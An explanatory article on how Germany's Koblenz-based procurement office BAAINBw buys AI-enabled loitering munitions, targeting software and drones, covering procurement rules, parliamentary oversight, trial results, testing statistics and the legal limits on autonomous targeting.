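# Koblenz and the BAAINBw: how the Bundeswehr buys AI-enabled and autonomous systems

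## What is the BAAINBw, and how does a purchase pass through Koblenz?

The Federal Office of Bundeswehr Equipment, Information Technology and In-Service Support (BAAINBw, after its German initials) buys, tests and maintains the equipment of the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. It is based in Koblenz, a city of about 115,000 people on the Rhine in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. It is responsible for equipment ranging from soldiers' personal kit to tanks, aircraft, warships and IT systems. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it has also begun buying attack drones that use artificial intelligence.

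The BAAINBw opened on 1 October 2012, according to its flyer *Bundesamt für Ausrüstung, Informationstechnik und Nutzung der Bundeswehr* (2026), whose title is the office's full German name. It combined the Federal Office of Defence Technology and Procurement (BWB), which had done the central buying since the late 1950s, with the Bundeswehr's information technology office (IT-AmtBw). It also took over the management of equipment in service from other parts of the Bundeswehr. One office therefore follows a product from the first technical proposal to disposal, helping to choose it and later certifying that it works.

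The BAAINBw is a civilian authority that answers to the Defence Ministry, though soldiers also work in it. In a brochure for suppliers, the Bundeswehr places it under the ministry's armaments directorate. Its president is Annette Lehnigk-Emden.

The two staff figures in circulation, roughly 13,000 and roughly 6,800, cover different groups of staff. In March 2026 BAAINBw put its total at about 12,900, including some 1,900 soldiers. That total includes the subordinate test centres, two research institutes and the naval arsenal in Wilhelmshaven. The office proper has 7,900 people, in Koblenz, neighbouring Lahnstein and other sites around Germany, and 6,800 is most likely an older count of this group. Koblenz alone must have fewer than 7,900 of these jobs, but even a good part of them makes the office one of the larger employers in a city of that size.

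The BAAINBw is also growing. It now has 11,000 civilian staff, while a year earlier BAAINBw (2025) counted 10,000 civilians and 1,800 soldiers. The number of contracts fell from 12,142 in 2024 to 11,560 in 2025, but this is weak evidence of anything because an order for spare parts and an order for frigates each count as one contract.

Six technical centres (Wehrtechnische Dienststellen, WTD), all outside Koblenz, do much of the testing. WTD 91 in Meppen is responsible for weapons and ammunition, WTD 61 in Manching for aircraft, and WTD 81 in Greding for information technology and electronics. The others deal with land vehicles (Trier), ships and naval weapons (Eckernförde), and protective technology (Oberjettenberg). A drone that carries a warhead and navigates by image recognition falls within the fields of at least three centres.

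### From a stated need to a signed contract

Suppose the army wants a loitering munition, an uncrewed weapon that can wait over an area before diving into a target (also called a one-way attack or kamikaze drone). *Project-based Procurement and In-Service Use* (2024), the Federal Ministry of Defense's internal rule A-1500/3, sets out the standard path for such a purchase.

Before the army can place an order in Koblenz, its request must go through the Bundeswehr's central planning, where it competes with every other need for priority and money. A project begins only once a planning measure is approved. If the planners rank a need low, it waits, and this wait does not count as a project delay because no project exists yet.

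Once the measure exists, the BAAINBw forms a project team and names its manager. The deputy comes from the Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning or, for IT projects, from the military's cyber command. The manager is responsible for the whole project and leads on how to meet the troops' requirements, while the deputy leads on what those requirements are. The team writes a ranked catalogue of requirements. For the munition, these might include how far it must fly, how long it must wait and whether it must still work when an enemy jams its radio link. The service that will use the weapon must countersign the catalogue, normally within five working days, and in larger projects this happens at the level of the service chief. If the project involves Bundeswehr IT, the cyber command must countersign too, and a delay in either signature can hold up the project.

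The team then compares possible solutions. The ministry wants products that are already on the market, and it permits changes that add capability only if the leadership of the service concerned has found them operationally indispensable. This makes market knowledge important, and Lehnigk-Emden said in Berlin in November 2026 that her office now surveys the market actively and centrally. Ehlke (2026) notes in *BAAINBw auf Marktsuche* that market surveys are old, and that the centre in Greding lists screening and testing IT products among its tasks. In Ehlke's reading, looking for suppliers early and pooling the findings across projects would be new, including findings about how far the product that sellers promise still is from something soldiers can use.

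All this must be done within six months. The result is a document called the "capability gap and functional requirement including proposed solution", which sets out all the options considered, even those rejected, with their costs and risks. Who decides on it depends on the project's category. The Chief of Defence, the Bundeswehr's top soldier, decides in category A, the highest; a director-general in the ministry decides in category B; and the planning office or the cyber command decides in categories C and D. For categories A and B, the ministry's armaments, policy, planning and budget directorates all contribute first. The decision should take ten working days, or fifteen in category A. Approval justifies both the need and the spending, so a rejection ends the project.

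After approval, the team turns the catalogue into a statement of work, which the future user must countersign again before the BAAINBw approaches any company. The contracting authority then chooses the type of award procedure, and the office invites offers and negotiates. This is the first stage at which outsiders can cause delay, because a losing bidder may ask a public procurement tribunal to review the award. The acceleration laws since 2022 have restricted this remedy.

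Before the BAAINBw can sign a contract worth more than 25 million euros, section 54 of the Federal Budget Code requires it to submit the negotiated draft to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The committee can approve the draft, refuse it, postpone it, or approve it subject to limits (a Maßgabebeschluss), such as a spending cap. Because the draft has already been negotiated, the BAAINBw may have to go back to the supplier if the committee insists on a change. On 4 November 2026 the committee passed six such projects in one sitting, worth almost 1.5 billion euros in total and about ten times the threshold on average, according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026). Because the threshold is a fixed sum, it covers more contracts as prices rise. Lehnigk-Emden reopened the argument about it in the summer of 2025, and Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025)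 describes a parliament trying to decide how much of its say it was willing to give up.

Below the threshold the committee does not have to see the draft, and much depends on controls inside the office and the ministry, which can fail. In October 2026 a career soldier at the office stood trial, accused of taking almost two million euros in bribes. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Koblenzer BAAINBw im Blick* (2026), he allegedly helped a firm where his partner was an authorised signatory to win lucrative contracts for cleaning ammunition boxes.

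### What the state has bought when it signs

The BAAINBw must always consider a framework agreement, a contract that fixes terms and a ceiling for later orders without obliging the state to place them all. The state is bound to buy only what is in the firm order. This is useful for a weapon whose design may look old in two years, because the office can stop ordering. It also means that a headline price may be the ceiling, with the state committed to only a fraction of it.

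BAAINBw's *Modernisierung der Feldlafette mittleres Maschinengewehr* (2026), for example, is a tender for a new machine-gun mount. The winner must deliver two samples for testing before the office may order up to 996 mounts under a framework agreement.

Qualification comes between the samples and series production. It is a set of tests to show that a system meets the contract's requirements. A-1500/3 uses the term "integrated compliance demonstration" for a combination of the manufacturer's evidence, the office's performance checks and a trial by future users in realistic scenarios. The project manager is responsible for the whole process. To save effort, the Federal Ministry of Defense wants the office to recognise tests that manufacturers, independent institutes or other governments have already done.

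At this stage, the users can withhold their statement of acceptance if the weapon fails their trial. The BAAINBw can also withhold its approval for in-service use, which certifies, among other things, that the product is safe to operate and suits its intended purpose. Alternatively, the office can grant the approval with restrictions and list the remaining tests, so the procedure allows troops to receive equipment before every test is complete.

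The German text of the rule, *Projektbezogene Bedarfsdeckung und Nutzung* (2024), from the defence ministry (BMVg), sends projects with an investment of at least 25 million euros back to the ministry's planners if costs rise by more than 15 per cent or by more than 25 million euros. For an urgent and unforeseen need on operations, the forces can apply for a fast-track purchase that should reach them within twelve months. Officials then work out a single solution, buy it on the market and skip the separate selection decision, so they compare alternatives less thoroughly.

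### Who chooses the target

Products labelled "AI-enabled" differ widely in what they leave to a person. Some software only assists, for example by sorting sensor data or marking a shape in a drone's video as a probable tank, and an officer decides what to do about it. The officer may catch the software's mistakes, but someone who has accepted two hundred good suggestions in a row may well accept a bad one too.

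Other software steers a weapon to a target that a person has chosen. The operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and the munition tracks that vehicle and flies into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link during the last stretch. The tracker can lose the vehicle or drift to a similar one beside it.

A weapon that selects its own target is given an area and a description, such as armoured vehicles in a certain valley, and its software determines which object fits. No person has looked at the object before the weapon strikes. The software has to distinguish a tank from anything else that might be in the valley, such as a school bus or a tractor, and nobody can list everything it must not hit.

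A loitering munition can be of either sort. The airframe, camera and warhead may be identical and only the software different, so an update could in principle turn a weapon that follows a human choice into one that makes the choice itself. This is awkward for a procurement office because its procedures attach approvals to products.

### Where AI strains the process

Under A-1500/3, the procedure for changing equipment already in service depends on the purpose of the change. A "product modification" repairs a fault, removes a danger or keeps the product usable. The BAAINBw can authorise it after consulting its budget commissioner, and the ministry has to decide only when the modification costs more than 25 million euros. A "product improvement" adds capability and, as a rule, needs a new planning measure, so it goes back to the start of the process.

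The distinction between a repair and an improvement is mostly clear for a tank, but less so for a recognition model. Suppose a model misses vehicles under camouflage netting, and the manufacturer retrains it on new images until it finds them. The retraining could count as repairing a weakness or as adding a capability. If the office treats it as an improvement, the update may arrive after the enemy has changed its netting again. If the office treats every retraining as a repair, software that behaves quite differently from the version the testers saw can enter service by the lighter route. People in a hurry will tend to choose that route, often for good military reasons.

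The ministry has a separate procedure for IT services, with standing teams and contracts that can be extended later, but it is normally used for services such as networks. *Neue Bundeswehr-Beschaffung nach US- und Ukraine-Vorbild* (Brandstetter, 2026) reports that the ministry set up a new steering body for uncrewed systems in 2026, the MOSABw, modelled on American and Ukrainian procurement. MOSA stands for "modular open systems approach". Open interfaces between a drone's parts let the Bundeswehr replace the software or a sensor without buying the whole drone again. This makes updates easier to install, though someone still has to check that the new version works.

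That is the harder problem, partly because of the number of tests required. Suppose a munition hits its target in 20 test flights out of 20. A munition with a true failure rate of 14 per cent would still do this about one time in twenty (0.86 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.05), so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. To lower that bound to 1 per cent, they need about 300 flights without a miss, and every flight with a live warhead uses up a munition.

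The same calculation applies to an ordinary shell, but physics lets engineers infer how a shell will behave in conditions between those they tested. They have much less basis for such inferences with a learned recognition model. Its performance depends on the images in its training data, so it may do well over a dry range in Lower Saxony in June and badly over snow, in smoke, or against a vehicle type that was rare in those images. The 300 flights therefore support a claim only about similar conditions. Manufacturers' own test results, which the office should recognise to save time, have the same limit, and the manufacturer may also have tested on scenes close to its training data.

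A-1500/3 does allow a more careful approach. Testing should start early and can proceed in parts, and an approval can carry restrictions, so the BAAINBw could approve a weapon only for the terrain and weather in which it has worked in tests, and widen the approval later. But a retrained model may lose an ability that the old one had, so after an update the earlier flights are weaker evidence of how the weapon will perform. Testers can run each new version thousands of times in simulation, provided that the simulated snow and smoke are realistic enough, and they can check that only with more flights.

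## How did the Bundeswehr come to buy attack drones from Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall?

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members of the Bundestag, including Social Democrats, were wary of letting the Bundeswehr arm drones (Defense News, 2026). By April 2025 the Defence Ministry had signed contracts for loitering munitions with two German manufacturers, and General Carsten Breuer, the Chief of Defence, was calling such weapons a game changer.

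These first contracts were for large-scale testing. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Calibre Defence's *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing* said that soldiers would have enough drones to test over an extended period whether they could do what the army needed. The Bundeswehr planned a year of tests, according to Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr procures loitering munition, and together with Latvia and Norway, anti-tank mines*. Its leadership would then decide whether to buy more, add suppliers or consider other systems. Panzerbrigade 45, which Germany is building up in Lithuania, would be the first to get a full set.

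The ministry did not name the manufacturers, but the trade press soon identified them as Helsing, a Munich company that makes the HX-2, and Stark, a Berlin company founded in 2024 that makes the drone now called Virtus. Helsing confirmed its order in July. WTD 51, a technical centre in Koblenz that is no longer one of the BAAINBw's six, was then testing the HX-2, as Fiorenza reported in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*. The ministry had already bought the weapons, so the troops were to do much of the comparing that normally comes before a purchase.

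### What the AI does

The HX-2 is an electric drone with X-shaped wings. It weighs 12 kilograms, has a range of 100 kilometres and reaches 220 kilometres an hour, according to Army Recognition. Defense News reports that while drones of this kind circle, AI software analyses their sensor data and proposes targets to an operator at a safe distance. Once the operator clears an attack, the drone locks on to the target and tries to hit it. The BAAINBw likewise describes weapons that find targets but attack them only after the operator has decided.

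Public statements about the HX-2 in particular give less detail. Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, mention AI for target recognition. Bloomberg has reported that the drone should also have AI components that let it fly without a pilot. A drone could be good at one of these abilities and bad at the other. Recognition helps the operator choose a target, while flight without a pilot matters most when jamming has cut the radio link.

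Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* describes Virtus as designed to seek its own targets so that it works even under jamming. This is hard to reconcile with the German authorities' account, because an operator cannot approve a target that the drone finds after losing its link.

### The trials of 2025

In October 2025 Virtus drones made four strike attempts in trials with British and German forces and hit nothing, according to a Financial Times report summarised by DroneXL (2026). Two attempts took place in Kenya, at the British Army exercise Haraka Storm, and two in Germany. An off-the-record source told Resilience Media for *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark* that both drones in Kenya had missed "considerably", and the battery of one apparently burst into flames. Helsing did much better, hitting five targets in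 the British trial and 17 in the German one, though its hit rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

Stark replied that the exercises were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. This claim and the account of two misses could both be true, because Virtus takes off and lands vertically and most of those missions may have ended in a landing.

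The third candidate was Rheinmetall, a far larger and older arms company. It took no part in the trials, according to the OECD's *German Military Procures AI-Enabled Drones Despite Test Failures* (2025), an AI-written summary for an incident database. The ministry nevertheless planned to pay each of the three companies about 300 million euros, for up to 12,000 drones in total. The title of DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) was premature, since the larger contracts came only in 2026.

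In December, after tests at the Altmark training centre, Breuer said that both the HX-2 and Virtus hit their targets more than 90 per cent of the time. If Virtus had already had a 90 per cent hit rate in October, and each attempt was independent, the chance of its four misses in a row would have been one in ten thousand. Either the drone improved very quickly or the December tests were easier, but Breuer's figure alone is not enough to tell which. In January, the press reported that Helsing and Stark were winning orders ahead of Rheinmetall.

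### Doubts before the vote

Drones in combat face an enemy trying to stop them, unlike drones on a training area in Germany. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Ukrainian regiment had had trouble launching the HX-2 and that jamming near the front had cut drones off from their operators. Those drones lacked the AI components for flight without a pilot. The newspaper Welt reported that about 40 per cent of one Ukrainian unit's missions ended in a hit or a near hit. The unit lost almost one drone in five to crashes at launch, jamming or technical defects, and about another 15 per cent to enemy fire or faulty target tracking. The antimilitarist research institute IMI (2026) collected these reports shortly before the budget committee voted.

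Helsing answered that the documented hit rate of the first flights was encouraging and that it was too early to draw conclusions from the front. It expected high hit rates in combat too, including under electronic warfare. The Ukrainian figures come from such different conditions that they do not refute Breuer's 90 per cent, but they make it a poor forecast of performance in war. If the AI components really were missing, the reports do not show whether the part of the HX-2 that should help most against jamming works.

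The dispute about Stark was over the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in the company. Jeanne Dillschneider, a Green member of the Bundestag, objected that Thiel "openly rejects our democracy" and that the government could not explain how much influence he had. Pistorius replied that the stake was a single-digit percentage and gave Thiel no access to the company's operations or insight into them. He and Andreas Schwarz, the Social Democrats' lead member on the defence budget, were satisfied with a written commitment from Stark. The commitment deals with formal control, but it came from the company that stood to win the contract.

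IMI's more basic complaint was that German politicians had argued in 2020 and 2021 largely about ethical criteria for using armed drones, but in 2026 argued about whether the drones worked. Schwarz defended the change, telling Defense News that Germany had to adapt to the realities of the world.

### What the budget committee approved

On 25 February 2026 the budget committee considered two draft contracts. The Bundestag's agenda, *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), lists both as "series procurement" of medium-range loitering munition systems and marks one as restricted. The committee approved a first order of about 269 million euros each from Helsing and Stark. The drafts allowed for much larger purchases. IMI, citing the Financial Times, puts the possible totals at 1.46 billion euros for Helsing and 2.86 billion for Stark, which together are about eight times the first orders.

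The committee capped each contract at 1 billion euros, which cut Helsing's possible total by about a third and Stark's by almost two thirds. It also required the ministry to report on progress.

Accounts differ on whether the ministry needs a new vote for orders below the cap. According to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026), it must return to the committee only for orders beyond the 1 billion euros. DroneXL (2026) also reports that a new vote depends on a ceiling, but a combined one of 2 billion euros, which might let one manufacturer exceed 1 billion if the other stayed below it. According to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, the committee votes on every further order. Defense News also reports that additional purchases need lawmakers' consent.

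This difference matters because, if the cap is the only limit, the ministry can spend up to 731 million euros per manufacturer without another vote. A cap would add little if every order needed the committee's approval anyway, which is some reason to prefer Table.Media's version. But the agenda for the same meeting includes a first order under an existing framework agreement for thermal imaging devices, so the committee does sometimes vote on single orders.

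A drone must also pass its qualification before the Bundeswehr may buy series systems, according to hartpunkt reporting cited in Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). For now, this condition matters more than the rule below the cap, because the large orders have to wait for the test results either way.

### What one drone costs

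According to Großwald, the first orders were for 4,300 HX-2 and 2,200 Virtus drones. At 269 million euros per order, that works out at about 62,600 euros for each HX-2 and 122,300 euros for each Virtus. The autumn 2025 plan, with 900 million euros for up to 12,000 drones, works out at 75,000 euros or more each.

None of these is a reliable unit price. The quantities are redacted in the official papers, so 4,300 and 2,200 are press figures. The firm orders reportedly cover only munitions for qualification, which seems unlikely to need 6,500 drones, since even a strict reliability test takes only about 300 flights per type. The quantities may therefore belong to a larger purchase than the one the 269 million euros pay for. If 4,300 were the number of HX-2 that the ministry could buy up to the cap of 1 billion euros, each would cost about 232,600 euros. But the contracts also include further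 development, so part of the money may not be for drones, and each drone would then cost less than such a calculation gives.

Still, the press figures do not look arbitrary. At the implied prices, 1.46 billion euros would buy about 23,300 drones from Helsing, and 2.86 billion would buy about 23,400 from Stark. Perhaps the ministry planned to buy equal quantities from both companies, or perhaps someone derived the 4,300 and 2,200 proportionally from such a plan. Either way, the prices would be averages over a programme of tens of thousands of drones, most of which the state has not ordered.

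### Buying a weapon that is still in development

The framework agreements run for seven years, according to DroneXL. That is a long time for a technology that both sides in Ukraine keep changing. The ministry therefore included an innovation clause, which is meant to keep the drones state of the art, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). Presumably the clause lets the BAAINBw obtain newer versions under the same contract instead of starting a new project. The contracts also set criteria for termination, and the government can drop a manufacturer whose drone fails qualification.

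The usual order of work has also changed. Development, testing, qualification and preparation for use partly overlap, and future users take part in the tests early so that their experience can still influence the design. Wiegold (2026) writes in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr* that neither drone is fully developed. Finishing a product after delivery would normally count as a mistake, but here it is part of the concept because, according to Wiegold, Germany is certainly short of time, though it may have enough money.

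The legal classification also saves time. Wiegold explains that these weapons count as munitions, not drones, so they need no certification as aircraft. The BAAINBw still requires proof that they are safe, work and have the intended effect. The classification suits a weapon that flies once and explodes, but it fits Virtus less well in training, since STARK (2026) advertises that soldiers can land the drone and reuse it repeatedly.

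IMI treated the unfinished state of both drones as an argument against buying them. Defense News also notes that overlapping stages usually increase the risk, especially with novel technology, and says lawmakers demanded reports for this reason. The financial risk is limited, because the state has committed to about 269 million euros per company, not the billions in the headlines. A delay would be harder to recover from, because Panzerbrigade 45 is to be fully operational by the end of 2027 and the ministry would have little time to find another drone if one failed late in its qualification.

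A third supplier reduces that danger. Schwarz told Defense News that with three manufacturers the government could spend future money on the best products, and that "we want to treat everybody equally". In February 2026 Rheinmetall announced that it had demonstrated its loitering munition, the FV-014, to a "potential NATO customer" at a range in Germany. Fiorenza (2026) reports in *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall* that the budget committee approved the purchase on 15 April. The parties signed the contract in Koblenz a week later. Rheinmetall thus became a supplier alongside two competitors whose drones had been through the 2025 trials.

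Joint Forces News' *Bundeswehr Orders Rheinmetall FV-014 Loitering Munitions* (2026), which reprints Rheinmetall's press release, puts the first order at about 300 million euros including tax. The framework agreement includes an option for a five-figure number of drones. The FV-014 carries a 4-kilogram warhead up to 100 kilometres and can stay in the air for 70 minutes. Stark says its Virtus can fly more than 130 kilometres and stay in the air for up to 90 minutes.

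### Live warheads at Meppen

On 19 November 2026 the BAAINBw announced that the HX-2 and Virtus had both passed their "hot strike" campaign, the tests with live warheads. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) reprints the release. Much of the testing took place at WTD 91 in Meppen, which has a firing range of about 200 square kilometres. The BAAINBw mentions only tests in the week of 9 to 15 November, but hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that Virtus finished in late August and the HX-2 in that November week.

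The tests covered the last part of an attack, from the approach to the explosion. Each drone had to hit its assigned targets reliably, and its warhead had to detonate properly and have the intended effect. One official photograph shows a Virtus flying low towards a Leopard 1, an old German battle tank.

The BAAINBw did not publish the number of shots or the share that hit, so it is unclear what hit rate "reliably" describes. Even ten hits out of ten would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The office also did not say whether the targets moved or whether anyone jammed the radio link, which was the problem reported from Ukraine. Because the testers set the targets, the campaign is weak evidence of how well the software finds targets by itself. The office may have good reason to withhold these details, since they could help an enemy. That would make the ministry's reports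 to parliament more important, because members of the budget committee may be the only outsiders who can ask for the figures.

The drones had to pass the campaign before soldiers could start training on them this year, and the BAAINBw expected the first deliveries before the end of December. On 24 November, the Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) described how Panzerbrigade 45 had used loitering munitions for the first time, in an exercise at Rūdninkai in Lithuania. The overall qualification of both drones was still under way. The brigade is to receive its regular equipment from 2027. Rheinmetall plans to deliver the first FV-014 in the first half of that year. Its qualification started later because the Bundeswehr bought it later.

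## Which other AI systems is it buying, and what must remain a human decision?

In November 2026, German troops tested software that helps find targets, days before the army first tried out the HX-2 and Virtus loitering munitions at the same training ground in Lithuania. Army chief Christian Freuding, who is due to become Chief of Defence in February, called both the munitions and the targeting software indispensable for modern warfare, according to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026). The software may have more influence on whom the brigade attacks than the AI inside the drones.

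### Uranos KI

The Bundeswehr wants Uranos KI (KI is German for AI) to let a battalion watch a large area on NATO's eastern flank with fewer soldiers. According to the trade newsletter wehrwirtschaft (2025), the system consists of sensors in the air and on the ground, a communications network, and base stations where an AI-supported command system combines the data. Defense News' *New projects bring German 2025 military equipment spending near 40bn* (2025) also mentions data from satellites and radar stations.

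Combining the data is harder than collecting it. Suppose a ground sensor picks up an engine behind a wood, and two minutes later a drone films a vehicle on the far side. The software has to determine whether this is one vehicle or two. Correctly matching the two detections gives the commander one object to think about instead of two alarms, but if the software wrongly merges two vehicles into one, nobody goes looking for the second.

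The project covers surveillance, but according to wehrwirtschaft it should also improve the chain from sensor to decision-maker to "effector", the military term for a weapon or anything else that acts on a target.

Two groups of companies are building rival versions, largely from components already on the market. Airbus Defence and Space leads one, with the drone maker Quantum Systems, B&W International and Lateration. Helsing leads the other, with Alpine Eagle and ARX Robotics. Each group has to deliver four complete systems by mid-2027, and development then continues with the soldiers who use them until mid-2028. On 3 December 2025 the budget committee approved the project, which has a ceiling of 136.2 million euros for both groups together, including options for up to ten more complete systems from each. If every option is used, that comes to 28 systems at just under 5 million euros each,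 although the sum also covers development and extra components.

heise's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr* described an earlier plan in which the two bids would compete until one won, and the winner's system would reach Lithuania as early as 2026. osna.fm's *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System* still expects a final choice before series production. But the options do not depend on the results of the last development phase, and the extra systems are due by mid-2028, just as that phase ends. To get them on time, the BAAINBw would have to order before it had the full results. It could also end up with both versions, which would keep two suppliers in business but leave the army to train its soldiers on two systems.

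Uranos KI extends a wider reconnaissance and strike network that the army has been testing since December 2025. Spartanat's *Test of an AI powered drone network* reports that the network successfully engaged stationary and moving targets in later, more complex trials. It also describes the project as on schedule for Lithuania in 2027. The BAAINBw has said less about the live-warhead tests at Meppen.

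### Clarity and thirty other tools

The software that the troops tested in November is called Clarity, and Helsing had presented it only that month. It searches large amounts of data for military forces, installations and positions, and prepares the findings so that soldiers can engage each target with a suitable weapon (*Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor*, 2026). The article's title calls it an alternative to Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to the US military. According to The Straits Times, Clarity also recommends what to do. An officer who rejects a recommendation needs a reason, and may have to look for it in more data than a person could read in time.

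So far this is a trial, not a purchase. Meanwhile, the Bundeswehr's cyber command is evaluating 30 AI tools to speed up battlefield decisions. Its chief, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, hopes for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expects full introduction in 2028, as The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026) reports. If Clarity is one of the 30, it has an advantage, because soldiers who have already practised with it will probably judge the others against it.

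### Helsing's software for combat aircraft

Helsing was working on software for German combat aircraft before it sold the Bundeswehr a drone. In 2023 the government chose Helsing and the Swedish company Saab to help equip the Eurofighter EK, a version of the fighter for detecting and jamming enemy radars. That August, the BAAINBw signed a contract with Helsing, Schönhofer Sales and Engineering and IBM's German subsidiary for the "AI backbone" of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), according to Schönhofer's parent company, Rohde & Schwarz (2023). The backbone was a software platform that others could use to develop AI for the aircraft that Germany, France and Spain planned to build together.

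The joint fighter project collapsed in June 2026 after a long dispute between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault. Germany then turned to a national project, the Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus (CFSN), whose software would link fighters, drones, satellites and other sensors. The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026), drawing on documents seen by Politico, describes a planned contract with Helsing worth 580 million euros. Helsing would deliver two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, two ground control stations, an operating system and the autonomy software. It would also provide a state-owned reference architecture, a blueprint that shows other companies how to connect their products.

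The ministry considered four possible main contractors, including Airbus and the missile maker MBDA, and found that only Helsing had supplied all the evidence it wanted. It planned to invoke a national-security exemption instead of holding a normal EU tender. It would reimburse Helsing's costs up to a ceiling, a common arrangement for experimental work because nobody can set a sensible fixed price for it. The budget committee would apparently not vote again before a second stage in 2027, so it would be approving that stage before knowing how the experiments had gone.

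By 4 November Helsing had given the BAAINBw the source code of the Mission Operating System Bundeswehr (MissionOSBw), which hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026) describes as the core of the project. This was the first release, and the state owns it, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026). With the source code, the office can have people outside Helsing inspect the program. In principle another company could also develop it further, though it would need engineers who understand the code about as well as those who wrote it.

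### Drones that watch and drones that catch

The army's new short-range reconnaissance drone uses AI more modestly. Twister, from Quantum Systems, weighs about 3.8 kilograms, takes off vertically and can fly for 90 minutes. AI evaluates data from its cameras and acoustic sensor, and the system can detect, classify and track objects. It can also navigate without satellite signals, which an enemy might jam. The operator gets a marked-up picture, and someone else later makes any decision to attack.

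The BAAINBw has signed a contract with Quantum Systems for up to 747 Twister drones, Chomsky reports in *Quantum Systems wins Bundeswehr contract to supply Twister drones*. The firm order covers 147, for about 16 million euros out of a possible 85 million, according to wehrwirtschaft. That is about 109,000 euros per system. Soldiers should have all 147 by 2028.

Twister, an unarmed drone, also needs a type approval from the Bundeswehr's aviation office. The HX-2 and Virtus are exempt from this airworthiness check because they are munitions. The difference makes some sense, since Twister will fly repeatedly, often over the army's own soldiers. But the approval covers only flight safety and does not test whether the AI can distinguish military from civilian vehicles.

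The orders and tenders of autumn 2026 also include TYTAN interceptors for mobile forces, ARGUS drones that throw nets over other drones, and EULE (German for "owl"), a small reconnaissance drone. None of these tasks necessarily requires AI. An interceptor, for example, can home in on heat or radar reflections, as missiles have done for decades.

Automation is easier to justify in an interceptor than in an attack drone because the target carries no people and there is little time for a human to approve the interception. A drone approaching at 200 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 18 seconds. The remaining dangers are falling debris and mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. Catching the drone in a net reduces the danger from debris, at least if the interceptor can carry the drone away.

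### An operating system of its own

In July 2026 the Bundeswehr announced that it wanted open software architectures in all future arms orders so that it could add AI to its weapons more quickly, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr will Waffensysteme mit KI aufrüsten können* (2026). hartpunkt's *MOSA* (2026) reports that by November it had been applying the principle to projects for some months. The Bundeswehr calls its version of this modular open systems approach MOSABw.

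In a closed drone, the recognition software, camera and autopilot exchange data in a way that only the manufacturer knows. If the software becomes outdated, the Bundeswehr has to accept that manufacturer's schedule and price for an update. An open interface uses a fixed, documented data format, so another company can write replacement software. With a common operating system, a program written for one drone could also run on others.

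In *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie* ("sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency"), Locker and Brink (2026) talk with Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, head of the ministry's innovation and cyber directorate, about why the Bundeswehr insists on its own operating system for drones. The title fits an arrangement in which companies write most of the software and the state controls how the parts connect. MissionOSBw follows the same idea, though Vetter may have been discussing a different system, one for smaller drones.

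This requires companies to document their interfaces, follow a common standard even where they think their own is better, and accept that a competitor's software may run on their aircraft. A manufacturer that had counted on years of paid upgrades may well ask for a higher initial price. Small software companies stand to gain because they could sell the Bundeswehr a recognition model without building a drone.

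Open interfaces do not make parts fully interchangeable. A recognition model trained on pictures from one camera may do worse with another, even if the data arrives in the right format. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If a drone from one company hits the wrong vehicle while running a second company's software, each can blame the other, and the BAAINBw will need test records for that combination to determine which company is responsible.

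The company that builds the common system gains an advantage over later bidders. Officials noticed this in the CFSN papers. The architecture is supposed to avoid dependence on any single supplier, but the first step gives the work to one company, Helsing. State ownership of the code reduces the problem, though Helsing will still know the system better than any later bidder.

### What the law requires

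In November 2026 the government told parliament that international and constitutional law set the same requirements for using armed uncrewed systems as for other weapons (answer 21/9054, summarised in the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme*, 2026). Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on people, so a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians from military targets has broken the rules, whatever the software does afterwards.

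The same answer leaves room for autonomy, because no treaty on the law of armed conflict expressly requires a person to approve each strike. Armies have long used weapons that work without such approval. The German AT2+ anti-tank mine, which Latvia ordered in 2025, has magnetic, seismic and pressure sensors and explodes only when its fuse detects the type of target it was programmed for, according to wehrwirtschaft. However, the mine stays where it lands, while a drone can search a whole valley, so the person launching the drone knows much less about what it will encounter.

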